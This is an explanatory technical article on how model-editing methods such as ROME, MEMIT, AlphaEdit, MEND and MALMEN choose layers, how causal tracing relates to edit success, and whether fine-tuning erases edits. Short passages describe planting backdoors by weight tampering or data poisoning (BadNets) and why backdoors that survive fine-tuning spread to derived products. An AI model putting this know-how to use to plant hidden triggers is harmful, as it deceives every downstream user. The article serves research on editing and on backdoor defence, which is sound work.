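# Where targeted weight edits sit in a deep network, and whether fine-tuning removes them

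## Layers, targeted edits and fine-tuning

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. To train it, an optimiser runs the network on examples, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, a procedure called gradient descent. People often want to change a trained network without repeating this process. A developer may want to correct an outdated fact in a language model, an engineer may want to repair one fault in an image classifier, and an attacker may want to plant a hidden behaviour. Each can do this by rewriting a small part of the weights. But after a network is released, other people usually train it further on their own data, which also changes the weights. Whether the rewritten part still works afterwards depends partly on where in the network it lies.

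### Layers and the residual stream

A deep network computes in successive steps called layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) from the layer before, multiplies it by matrices of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result. A three-layer network computes f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), where x is the input. A layer's depth is its position in this chain, with early layers near the input and late layers near the output. In a classifier, the last layer, called the head, turns the features computed by earlier layers into class scores. Because the functions are nested, changing one layer alters the inputs of every layer after it but does not affect the layers before it.

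Language models are mostly transformers, and in a transformer the layers add to a vector instead of replacing it. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector as the residual stream, which every part of the network reads from and writes to. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, write the step at layer l as

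h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h is the running vector, a is the contribution of attention, and m is the contribution of the MLP block. Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the MLP block processes each token position separately. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers, so its final vector is the token's initial vector plus 56 contributions, two from each layer.

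Since the layers' contributions add up, several layers can each supply part of the change needed for a single edit. But each layer computes its contribution from the running vector it receives, so an edit at layer 3 changes what layers 4 to 28 receive. When Meng and colleagues edit a run of layers, they therefore go from early to late and recompute the internal activity after each one.

### The MLP block as a store of keys and values

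Most factual edits change the MLP block. It holds two weight matrices with a nonlinear function f between them. The first matrix compares the incoming vector x with a few thousand stored vectors k and gives one coefficient for each. The second matrix holds an output vector v for each coefficient, and the block adds these up:

m = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + f(x·k₃)v₃ + …

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpreted this as a memory in which the k vectors are keys and the v vectors are values. They examined a 16-layer language model with 4,096 such pairs in every layer. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they retrieved the training passages that produced the largest coefficients. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as passages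 ending in the same word. In higher layers they were mostly about meaning. For example, one key in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. In up to 3.5% of cases in the upper layers, the word that a value vector promoted most strongly matched the word that followed the passage that best activated its key. This is well above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but the link is weak, and it was nearly absent in the lower ten layers. A single key-value pair also seldom determined a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's pairs, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual pair.

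That makes it hard to change a fact by altering one pair. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, instead treat the block's whole output matrix as the store, and most later work on editing follows them. A key is the full input vector to that matrix, and a value is the full output vector. In their running example, GPT-2 XL (a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters) processes a sentence about the Space Needle. At the last token of the name, the block forms a key that represents the tower, and the matrix maps this key to a value from which later layers derive "Seattle". To make the model place the tower in Paris, an editor needs a new matrix that maps this key to a different value and leaves the values for all other keys almost unchanged.

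### What an edit is, and where it sits

Let W(l) stand for the weights of layer l before a change and W′(l) for the weights after it. A targeted edit is the set of differences

Δ(l) = W′(l) − W(l),

one for each layer, which somebody makes in order to alter one behaviour and leave the rest alone. The edited layers are those in which Δ(l) is not zero. The definition does not depend on how the change came about: anyone who holds both versions of a network can subtract one from the other.

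There are two common ways to measure where a targeted edit sits. One is to calculate what share of the changed weights falls in each layer. The other is to divide the size of the change in each layer by the size of that layer's weights, ‖Δ(l)‖ / ‖W(l)‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The two measures can give very different results. For example, in a network of three layers with 400 weights each, where every weight is either 0.5 or −0.5, each layer has size √400 × 0.5 = 10. Suppose an edit shifts 100 weights in layer 1 by 0.01, 16 weights in layer 2 by 0.05, and 9 weights in layer 3 by 1, which is enough to turn −0.5 into 0.5.

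| Layer | Weights changed | Share of all changed weights | Size of change | Size relative to the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80% | √100 × 0.01 = 0.1 | 1% |
| 2 | 16 | 12.8% | √16 × 0.05 = 0.2 | 2% |
| 3 | 9 | 7.2% | √9 × 1 = 3 | 30% |

This edit is early by count but late by relative size. Dividing the counts by the number of weights in each layer gives 25%, 4% and 2.25%, which keeps the layers in the same order and so does not resolve the difference between the two measures.

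Counting changed weights is a poor way to measure edits made by formula. Many of these are rank-one edits, in which the change to a matrix is the product of a column vector u and a row vector v. This usually changes nearly every entry, if only slightly. GPT-J's MLP output matrix measures 4,096 by 16,384, so editing one fact can change about 67 million weights. The relative size of the change is a better measure, but it ignores direction. For a key k, a rank-one edit adds u multiplied by the dot product v·k to the output. This addition is zero when k is perpendicular to v and can be large when the two align, so an edit with a small relative size may still determine the answer to a particular question.

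### Who or what makes the edit

Locate-then-edit methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit choose the layers in advance and compute the weight change by formula. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) points out that they still involve some training, because they use gradients to find the output the matrix should produce, though not to adjust the matrix itself. Learned editors such as MEND are auxiliary networks trained beforehand to turn the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. According to Meng and colleagues, they take about a tenth of a second per edit, compared with two seconds for ROME, but need hours or days of preparation. A simpler option is to train a single layer briefly on the new fact while keeping the others fixed.

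Another approach, weight-space programming, dates from November 2026. A general-purpose language model inspects a network's weights and writes new ones without gradient training. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) traces the term to a blog post of 2 November by Takehi and colleagues at MIT's computer science laboratory. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edits two smaller language models, with at most 50 requests to run the model during each search. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) stresses that the editing model itself decides what to inspect and what to write. Researchers can therefore observe which layer it chooses, whereas the designer of a formula chooses the layer beforehand.

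An attacker can also change a network without editing its weights directly, by poisoning the training data. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the classic demonstration, BadNets, the attackers stamped a small patch onto a few training images and gave those images a false label, and the network learned the backdoor through ordinary training. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, class this separately from tampering with a finished model's weights, because cleaning the training data can stop the poisoning but not the tampering.

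### Kinds of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the further training of a model on new data. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while partial fine-tuning can change only chosen layers and keeps the rest frozen. For example, in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) train only the layers of GPT-2 XL beyond the 10th, 20th, 30th or 40th, or only a window of five layers.

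Low-rank fine-tuning saves memory in another way. LoRA, the standard method, freezes the original matrix W and trains an addition BA, where B is a tall thin matrix and A a short wide one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with an inner dimension of 8 adjusts 65,536. Adding BA can still change every entry of W, but only along at most eight directions. DoRA, a variant, adjusts the magnitude and direction of the weights separately, which brings it closer to full fine-tuning.

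After fine-tuning, each layer of an edited model contains its original weights plus the edit, Δ, plus the change from fine-tuning. Nothing steers that change towards cancelling the edit, and Wen and Zhang even filter their training data so that none of it bears on the edited facts. An edit can thus stop working while Δ is still in the weights, so researchers judge survival mainly by what the model does.

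### Measures of success

The usual test set for factual edits is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built from 21,919 records of false statements. One record changes the position of Percy Snow, an American football player, from linebacker to "goaltender". Efficacy is the share of edits that succeed on the prompt used for editing. Paraphrase success is the share that succeed on reworded prompts, some of which follow an irrelevant sentence. Neighbourhood success measures damage by the share of prompts about similar subjects, here other linebackers, for which the model still gives the old, correct answer a higher probability than the new one.

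On CounterFact, an edit counts as effective if it makes the new answer more probable than the old one. Suppose an edit is meant to replace "linebacker" with "goaltender", and the edited model gives "goaltender" a probability of 4%, "linebacker" 3% and "quarterback" 20%. The edit counts as a success, although the model would most likely write "quarterback". It would fail on the other common test set, a collection of questions and answers called zsRE (short for zero-shot relation extraction), where the new answer must rank first among all possible words. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) suggest that this stricter criterion is the likely reason fine-tuning appears to harm edits more on zsRE than on CounterFact. The test set does not fully determine the criterion, however. Wen and Zhang take their facts from CounterFact but require the new answer to be the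 model's top choice, ignoring filler words such as "the".

Scores should also be compared with those of the unedited model. Before any edit, GPT-J already gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one in about 15% of CounterFact cases, and it answers 26% of the zsRE questions correctly. zsRE has a stricter test of success than CounterFact but a weaker test of damage, because it checks only a randomly drawn, unrelated fact. When Meng and colleagues trained one layer of GPT-2 XL on new facts, accuracy on zsRE's unrelated facts fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%, while neighbourhood success on CounterFact fell from 78.1% to 40.4%.

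Backdoors have their own two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker intended, usually by predicting one target class. Abbasi and colleagues define it over the whole test set, including inputs that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, an accurate model with no backdoor would therefore score around 10%, so a defender who lowers the rate to that level has no backdoor left to remove.

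### Two reasons to care

Cheng and colleagues name two opposing practical aims behind the question of whether edits survive fine-tuning. The owner of a model wants corrections to last, because otherwise somebody has to repeat them in every version that customers or colleagues derive from the model. The recipient of a model wants hidden changes removed, because a backdoor that survives fine-tuning passes into every product built on the network. An owner knows which layers the edit changed, can freeze them during later training, and can rerun the edited prompts to check whether the answers hold. A recipient usually has only the finished weights, with no earlier copy to subtract and no knowledge of the trigger.

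## How editing formulas decide which layers change

The formulas in ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute new weights for whichever layers the user chooses. If an edited model differs from the original only in layers 3 to 8, that is because the user chose those layers. The formulas determine the direction in which each chosen matrix changes and, when several layers share an edit, how much each one contributes.

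### ROME: one association in one matrix

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes the output matrix W of a single MLP block. It needs a key kₑ that represents the subject of the fact and a value vₑ that makes the model give the new answer. To obtain the key, Meng and colleagues use the model to generate 50 random snippets of 2 to 10 tokens and place the subject's name after each one. They then average the vectors that enter W at the last token of the name, so that the key depends less on the preceding text.

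To find the value, the method replaces W's output at the last token of the name with a trial vector, then adjusts that vector by gradient descent until the model completes the prompt with the new answer. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a", since an edit that changes the tower's location to Paris should not change what kind of thing it is.

The remaining task is to find a change Δ that makes W map kₑ to vₑ and disturbs other outputs as little as possible. Let the columns of K be a large sample of ordinary keys, and let g = vₑ − Wkₑ be the gap between the desired output and the present one. The problem is then to

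minimise ‖ΔK‖² subject to Δkₑ = g.

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives ΔC = Λkₑᵀ, where C = KKᵀ and Λ is an unknown column vector. Multiplying by C⁻¹ from the right gives Δ = Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ, which is a column times a row and so has rank one. The constraint then fixes Λ. Since Δkₑ must equal g, Λ is g divided by the number kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ, and the full update is

Δ = g (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ).

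Up to a constant factor, C is the uncentred covariance of the ordinary keys, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. It records which directions ordinary keys use heavily, and its inverse steers the edit away from them. For any other key k, the output changes by s × g, where

s = (kᵀC⁻¹kₑ) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ).

A key with s = 1 receives the whole edit, and a key with s = 0 receives none of it.

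A 2-by-2 matrix is enough to see this at work. Let W = [1 0; 0 1], with a semicolon between the rows, so that W returns every key unchanged. The sample contains five ordinary keys, four of them (1, 0) and one (0, 1), which makes C = [4 0; 0 1]. The new key is (1, 1), and its value should be (1, 3). The calculation runs as follows:

- g = (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2)
- C⁻¹kₑ = (0.25, 1)
- kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25
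- Δ = [0 0; 0.4 1.6]
- W′ = W + Δ = [1 0; 0.4 2.6]

The new matrix maps (1, 1) to (1, 3), as required. It shifts the output for the common key (1, 0) by only 0.4, to (1, 0.4), but shifts the output for the rare key (0, 1) by 1.6, to (0, 2.6). The total squared disturbance over the five ordinary outputs is 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2. If the editor ignored the covariance by replacing C with the identity matrix, the change would be [0 0; 1 1], which shifts all five outputs by 1 and gives a total of 5.

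W, K, C, kₑ and vₑ all belong to one layer, and the derivation does not compare that layer with any other. The formula also does not require an MLP block, because any linear map can store keys and values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to several different matrices in Mamba, a non-transformer language model, and compares the results. Meng and colleagues chose the middle layers of GPT models by causal tracing, an experiment that restores single internal states in a run with a garbled subject. They conjectured that any middle MLP block could store any fact equally well.

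### MEMIT: many facts and a range of layers

ROME's constraint covers one fact at a time. To insert thousands together, Meng and colleagues built MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), which drops the constraint and minimises two squared errors at once, one for the old associations and one for the new. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats this as the main difference between the two methods: ROME imposes the new association as an equality, and MEMIT only as a least-squares goal. With the new keys as columns of Kₑ and their gaps as columns of G, the update to one matrix is

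Δ = G Kₑᵀ (λM + KₑKₑᵀ)⁻¹.

Here M is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys, and λ sets how much weight the old associations receive. Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical value for λ. A scaling factor like this cancels out in ROME, but here it changes the result. For a single new fact, the edit closes only the fraction q / (1 + q) of the gap, where q = kₑᵀ(λM)⁻¹kₑ. This fraction is always below 1. In the 2-by-2 example, with λM = [4 0; 0 1], q is 1.25 and the edit closes 56% of the gap, so the output is about (1, 2.11) instead of (1, 3). Doubling λ lowers the share to 38%.

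MEMIT makes up for such shortfalls by using several layers. It first searches for a vector z that would produce the new answer if it replaced the running vector h(L) at the last layer of the chosen range, L. Then, at each layer l in turn, it sets the desired contribution to

r(l) = (z − h(L)) / (L − l + 1).

Each layer's change should close a share of the gap remaining after the earlier changes, equal to that gap divided by the number of layers left, including the current one. Meng and colleagues justify spreading the edit across layers by citing earlier work in which smaller weight changes made edits more robust. If five layers have similar keys, splitting one change into five equal parts reduces the sum of the squared changes from 1 to 5 × 0.2² = 0.2.

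Suppose the range is layers 4 to 8 and the gap is 1. If every layer supplies exactly what the rule assigns, the first contributes 1/5, the next 0.8/4, and so on, which comes to 0.2 each. If every layer supplies only half of its assignment, the result is different:

| Layer | Gap before the change | Layers left | Assigned | Supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.000 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 4 | 0.225 | 0.113 |
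| 6 | 0.788 | 3 | 0.263 | 0.131 |
| 7 | 0.656 | 2 | 0.328 | 0.164 |
| 8 | 0.492 | 1 | 0.492 | 0.246 |

The last layer contributes two and a half times as much as the first, and about a third of the total contribution. A quarter of the gap remains. A rule designed to divide the edit equally therefore shifts it towards the later layers in the range whenever layers fall short of their assigned shares, and the least-squares formula makes each matrix fall short.

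The layers in between can strengthen or reverse this tendency, because they respond to a change at layer 4 before it reaches layer 8. If they doubled its effect from 0.2 to 0.4, the four remaining layers would each have to supply only 0.15, and the first layer would contribute the most. The rule also depends on the assumption that a vector that works at layer 8 is the right one to write at layer 4. The residual stream carries the vector forward, but the layers in between also take it as input, and the formula for a single matrix has no term for how they respond.

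Even if every layer MEMIT edits contributed equally to the running vector, the relative size of the weight change, ‖Δ(l)‖ / ‖W(l)‖, could differ from layer to layer. A layer with longer keys needs a smaller change to its matrix to shift the output by a given amount.

MEMIT stores many facts far more reliably than repeated use of ROME. After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, Meng and colleagues measured an efficacy of 96.7% for MEMIT and 21.0% for ROME applied one fact at a time. ROME also reduced accuracy on unrelated facts from 27.0% in the unedited model to 0.9%. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of spreading edits across layers, because MEMIT also solves for all facts together.

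### AlphaEdit: a change in directions that ordinary keys hardly use

In both methods, the covariance only discourages disturbance. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to prevent it. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, form the matrix KKᵀ, and split it into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the sampled keys lie along it. They discard every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and use the rest to build a projection matrix P, which removes the part of any key that lies in the discarded directions. The edit then takes the form ΔP. For an ordinary key k, Pk is close to zero, so the edit adds almost nothing to the output.

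Since the projection already protects existing knowledge, Fang and colleagues drop the corresponding error term from MEMIT's objective. They add a penalty on the size of the change and a term that protects earlier edits. For the first batch of edits, the solution is

ΔP = G KₑᵀP (KₑKₑᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. For one fact, this supplies the fraction p / (1 + p) of the gap, where p = kₑᵀPkₑ is the squared length of the part of the key that survives the projection. Return to the 2-by-2 example, but suppose that (1, 0) is now the only ordinary key. Then P = [0 0; 0 1], p = 1, and the change is [0 0; 0 1]. The common key keeps its exact output, while the new key moves from (1, 1) to (1, 2), half of the way to its target. A key that lay entirely in the used directions would not move at all.

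Fang and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit preserves the output for protected keys, but the proof assumes eigenvalues of exactly zero and covers only keys that the sample represents. In tests, AlphaEdit's protection was good but partial. After 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, neighbourhood success was 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT, compared with 89.5% in the unedited model. Efficacy was 98.9% with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT.

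Because P comes from the keys of one layer, an editor has to compute it separately for each layer in the range. The projection changes the direction of the edit inside a matrix, but the user still chooses which layers to edit. Cheng and colleagues suspect that these little-used directions are also why AlphaEdit's edits are easily lost in fine-tuning.

### MEND and MALMEN: edits from gradients

A learned editor turns the gradient of the error into a weight change. For a matrix W with input u, each token contributes δuᵀ to this gradient, where δ is the gradient of the error with respect to W's output. Because δuᵀ is a rank-one matrix, two vectors are enough to describe it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, they hold only 8,192 numbers. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, an editor that uses this compact form. A small auxiliary network takes u and δ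 and returns altered versions ũ and δ̃. The edit then subtracts α δ̃ũᵀ from W for each token, where α is a step size.

Before training, the auxiliary network only normalises its inputs, so its edits are close to ordinary gradient steps. Each training step edits a copy of the language model with one question and answer, then tests that copy on a rephrased question and on an unrelated input. Training then adjusts the auxiliary network to raise the probability of the new answer on the rephrased question and to keep the predictions on the unrelated input unchanged.

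Before training MEND, its designers choose which matrices it may edit. In GPT and BERT models, they choose both MLP matrices in each of the last three blocks. In T5 and BART models, they choose both MLP matrices in each of the last two blocks of the encoder and of the decoder. Training then learns a separate step size for each layer, so optimisation partly decides how the edit is distributed among the selected layers.

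When MEND edits several facts at once, it adds up the separate changes, which can then cancel one another. For example, suppose the output should rise by 1 for the key (1, 0) and fall by 1 for the key (0.8, 0.6). The separate changes are the rows (1, 0) and (−0.8, −0.6), which sum to (0.2, −0.6). This sum raises the output for the first key by only 0.2 and lowers it for the second by only 0.2, so four fifths of each edit is lost. The row (1, −3) would make both edits exactly, but it is a larger change.

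MALMEN finds such a joint solution. Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, keep MEND's auxiliary network, but use each separate change only to calculate the shift in output that it would cause for its own key. With the keys as columns of U and the shifts as columns of D, they then solve for one change:

Δ = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

This solution has almost the same form as MEMIT's update, except that the shifts come from a trained network instead of a separate search for each fact, and the identity matrix scaled by a learned λ replaces the covariance of ordinary keys. In a test with 512 edits to the small version of GPT-2, it achieved 99.7% edit success, against 52.2% for simple addition.

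MALMEN calculates the changes to all selected layers together, each from its own gradients and using keys from the unedited model, with no rule for spreading the edit across layers. The edits to earlier layers then alter the keys that reach later ones, a problem MEMIT avoids by rerunning the model. Tan and colleagues reply that ordinary fine-tuning also updates many layers at once, and that both methods usually do better with more layers. This is a practical defence that doesn't bound the error caused by the altered keys.

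As a reason to apply these editors to late layers, Mitchell and colleagues cite the finding by Geva and colleagues that MLP blocks hold more meaningful patterns in the upper part of a network. This finding is only a loose guide to which layers to edit, since ROME relies on the same key-value view of MLP blocks and edits much earlier layers. A more specific reason is the tokens at which the editors work. By default, MALMEN uses only the tokens at which the model produces the answer. There, the vector in a late layer already contains what attention has gathered about the subject, and a change acts almost directly on the output. ROME writes at the subject's name, so a later attention block still has to carry the change to the end of the prompt. Editing late layers also takes less computation, because the gradient passes back through only a few blocks.

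### Default layers in named models

Users often adopt a layer from an earlier paper or a software package. *CounterMoral* (2026), a test of edits to moral judgements, applies ROME at the EasyEdit library's default layer without causal tracing. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) keeps MEMIT's original layer range for GPT-J. For LLaMA, it moves the range two layers later and lowers λ from 15,000 to 4,000. The table gives settings from these and other studies.

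| Method | Model | Layers edited | Setting reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-J (28 layers) | 6 | Hase and colleagues |
| ROME | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | 6 | Wen and Zhang |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | 6 | Wen and Zhang |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 3 to 8 | Meng and colleagues |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 3 to 8 | Wen and Zhang |
| MEMIT | LLaMA | 5 to 10 | *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* |
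| MEND | GPT-J | last 3 | Mitchell and colleagues |
| MALMEN | GPT-J | last 6 | Tan and colleagues |
| MALMEN | GPT-2 XL | 43 to 48 | Wen and Zhang |
| MALMEN | Llama 3 8B | 27 to 32 | Wen and Zhang |

Layer numbers in two studies may differ by one only because some authors count from 0 and others from 1. Layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J in the MEMIT paper, for example, appear elsewhere as layers 4 to 9.

The same layer number can also mean different relative depths in different models. Layer 6 is a fifth of the way through GPT-J but an eighth of the way through GPT-2 XL. Settings can also vary widely for a single method. To insert a fact by training one layer, Wen and Zhang choose layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, while Tan and colleagues follow Meng and colleagues and choose layer 21 of GPT-J. Wen and Zhang did try alternatives for MALMEN, and chose the last six layers because later layers gave a higher rate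 of successful edits.

### What the formulas leave open

ROME's equation has a solution at every layer, so a successful edit at the default layer is weak evidence that the layer is a good choice. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) applied ROME to 652 facts at nine layers of GPT-J. They scored each edit by how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability it achieved. The average was 99% at layer 6, the default, and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. The last layer is an exception because ROME writes at the subject's name, and no attention remains after that layer to carry the change to the position where the answer appears.

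By ROME's formula, a good layer would be one where rephrased prompts about the subject produce keys with s near 1, so that they receive the whole edit, and prompts about similar subjects produce keys with s near 0. But s depends on the keys that a trained model forms at that layer, which cannot be derived from the formula. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at each layer of GPT-2 XL, edits carried over to rephrased prompts best at the 18th layer, well beyond the layer 6 that Wen and Zhang used in the same model. The formulas' objectives also balance the new fact against existing knowledge only at the time of editing, with no term for how fine-tuning will later change the matrix.

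## Experiments that edit one layer at a time

Only experiments can show which layer works best for an edit. Users of locate-then-edit methods mostly choose layers in roughly the first third of the network. This may be because the model carries facts there, because edits there generalize better to rephrased questions or do less damage to other facts, or because users copied earlier settings. To tell these reasons apart, researchers vary the edited layer while keeping the model, the facts and the method the same.

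### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layers by causal tracing, which measures how much a single internal state contributes to a correct answer. It requires three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model usually loses the answer "Seattle".
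3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean state, at one token and one layer.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

(p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted).

In one example from Hase and colleagues, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring a state raised the probability to 50%, it would recover 49.9 of the 92.2 percentage points lost, an effect of 54%.

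Across 1,000 factual statements, noise lowered the probability GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention separately at that token. Restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs only 1.6. Because a single block contributes little, this test restored ten neighbouring layers at once, so its peak identifies a range of layers, not a single one.

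In a further test, Meng and colleagues held the MLP blocks at the last subject token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring those in higher layers kept most of its effect. Early states therefore act mainly through the MLP blocks that follow them. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies these facts to the end of the prompt. They therefore designed ROME, and later MEMIT, to edit these blocks. ROME gave better average results when it edited middle layers at the last subject token, which they took as confirmation.

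Researchers still choose layers this way. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the tracing on Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model, and edits layers 3 to 10, where severing the MLP blocks has the largest effect relative to severing attention.

### Whether tracing predicts where an edit works

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a particular fact reveals where to edit it, which agreement between averages does not show. They used the 652 facts and nine layers of GPT-J from their ROME experiment. For each fact and layer, they restored five layers at a time and took the largest tracing effect at any token. Many facts had their strongest effects outside the usual editing range of layers 4 to 9, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

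If tracing were a good guide, ROME would succeed more at layers with larger effects. At layer 6, however, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained:

| Factors in the regression | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
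| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The 94.7% figure is high mainly because ROME fails at the last layer, and it does not mean that layer 6 is much better than layer 13. Scores at the other layers are almost uniform, which also leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, with zsRE, with GPT-2 XL, and with a form of tracing that sets states to zero.

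They then changed the editing task to bring it closer to tracing. Instead of inserting a false answer, the editor had to do one of the following:

- bring back the answer that the model gives when noise hides the subject
- erase the true answer
- make the true answer more probable
- make the model give the true answer although noise hides the subject, a task they call fact forcing

The experiments used ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five. Across all tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and tracing results never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most clearly in fact forcing by fine-tuning, where it added about 3 points, compared with 1.5 elsewhere. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

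Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model accumulates at earlier or later layers. If so, the layers where tracing shows a fact is carried may differ from those where editing can change it. They leave open how this fits with the finding that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that it should matter where new information enters the residual stream.

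Two later studies support the idea of overriding. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a ROME edit, the original answer was still among the model's ten most probable next tokens in 46% of cases. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) likewise suggests that edits may add a signal without altering what the model has stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a single attention head at which editing works as well as fine-tuning the whole model, in a case where the behaviour clearly cannot be localised. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour was stored at the edited place.

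The traces are also unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the layer that tracing identifies for the Eiffel Tower's location is 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Moir* (2026) reports that instruction tuning shifts the trace's peak from layer 8 to layer 14 in Qwen3.

Tracing may still identify a good region on average. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared tracing effect with edit success across layers in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working well beyond the layers that tracing identified. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by testing them.

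### Sweeps on newer models

Several studies have tried edits throughout newer models or let a trained selector choose the layers:

| Model | Editing method | Best or most frequent choice | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ROME or MEMIT, one layer | 1 | Yoon and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT, four layers | 1 to 4 | Park and Jo |
| Llama 3 8B | Learned editor | 13 | *HiEdit* |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT, four layers | 7 to 10 | Park and Jo |
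| LLaDA 8B | MEMIT, four layers | 4 to 7 | Park and Jo |
| Dream 7B | MEMIT, four layers | 4 to 7 | Park and Jo |
| Qwen3.5 2B | LoRA, eight layers | 9 to 16 | *LSTMem* |

Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, made 1,000 separate edits at every layer of Llama 3 8B. Counting from 0, layer 1 gave the best balance of efficacy (100%), paraphrase success (98%) and neighbourhood success (86%). They found that layer 1 was also best for Llama 2, for which earlier work recommended layer 5. Some studies, including *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, took layer 5 from that work. Copying earlier studies can explain why people use a particular layer number, but it cannot explain the general preference for early layers, because ROME and MEMIT also do best in early or early-to-middle layers when researchers test the alternatives.

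The best layer to edit depends on both the model and the method. Park and Jo's best range for Dream starts three layers earlier than their best range for Qwen2.5, even though Dream began as a copy of Qwen2.5 and was then trained further in a different way. In Llama 3 8B, Yoon and colleagues found layer 1 best for ROME. *HiEdit* (2026) trains a selector to choose layers for a learned editor in the style of MEND, and in the same model its selection included layer 13 for more than 88% of 2,000 zsRE facts.

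The best layer to edit depends less on the particular fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a more stable version of ROME to find the best layer for each fact in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, and compared the results with those of the best single layer for a whole test set. On CounterFact, the single layer achieved 98.7% success in GPT-2 XL, 99.95% in Llama 2 and 100% in Gemma 3, while the best layer per fact achieved 100% in all three. The gaps are small even though the per-fact layers had the advantage of being chosen from many attempts after the results were known.

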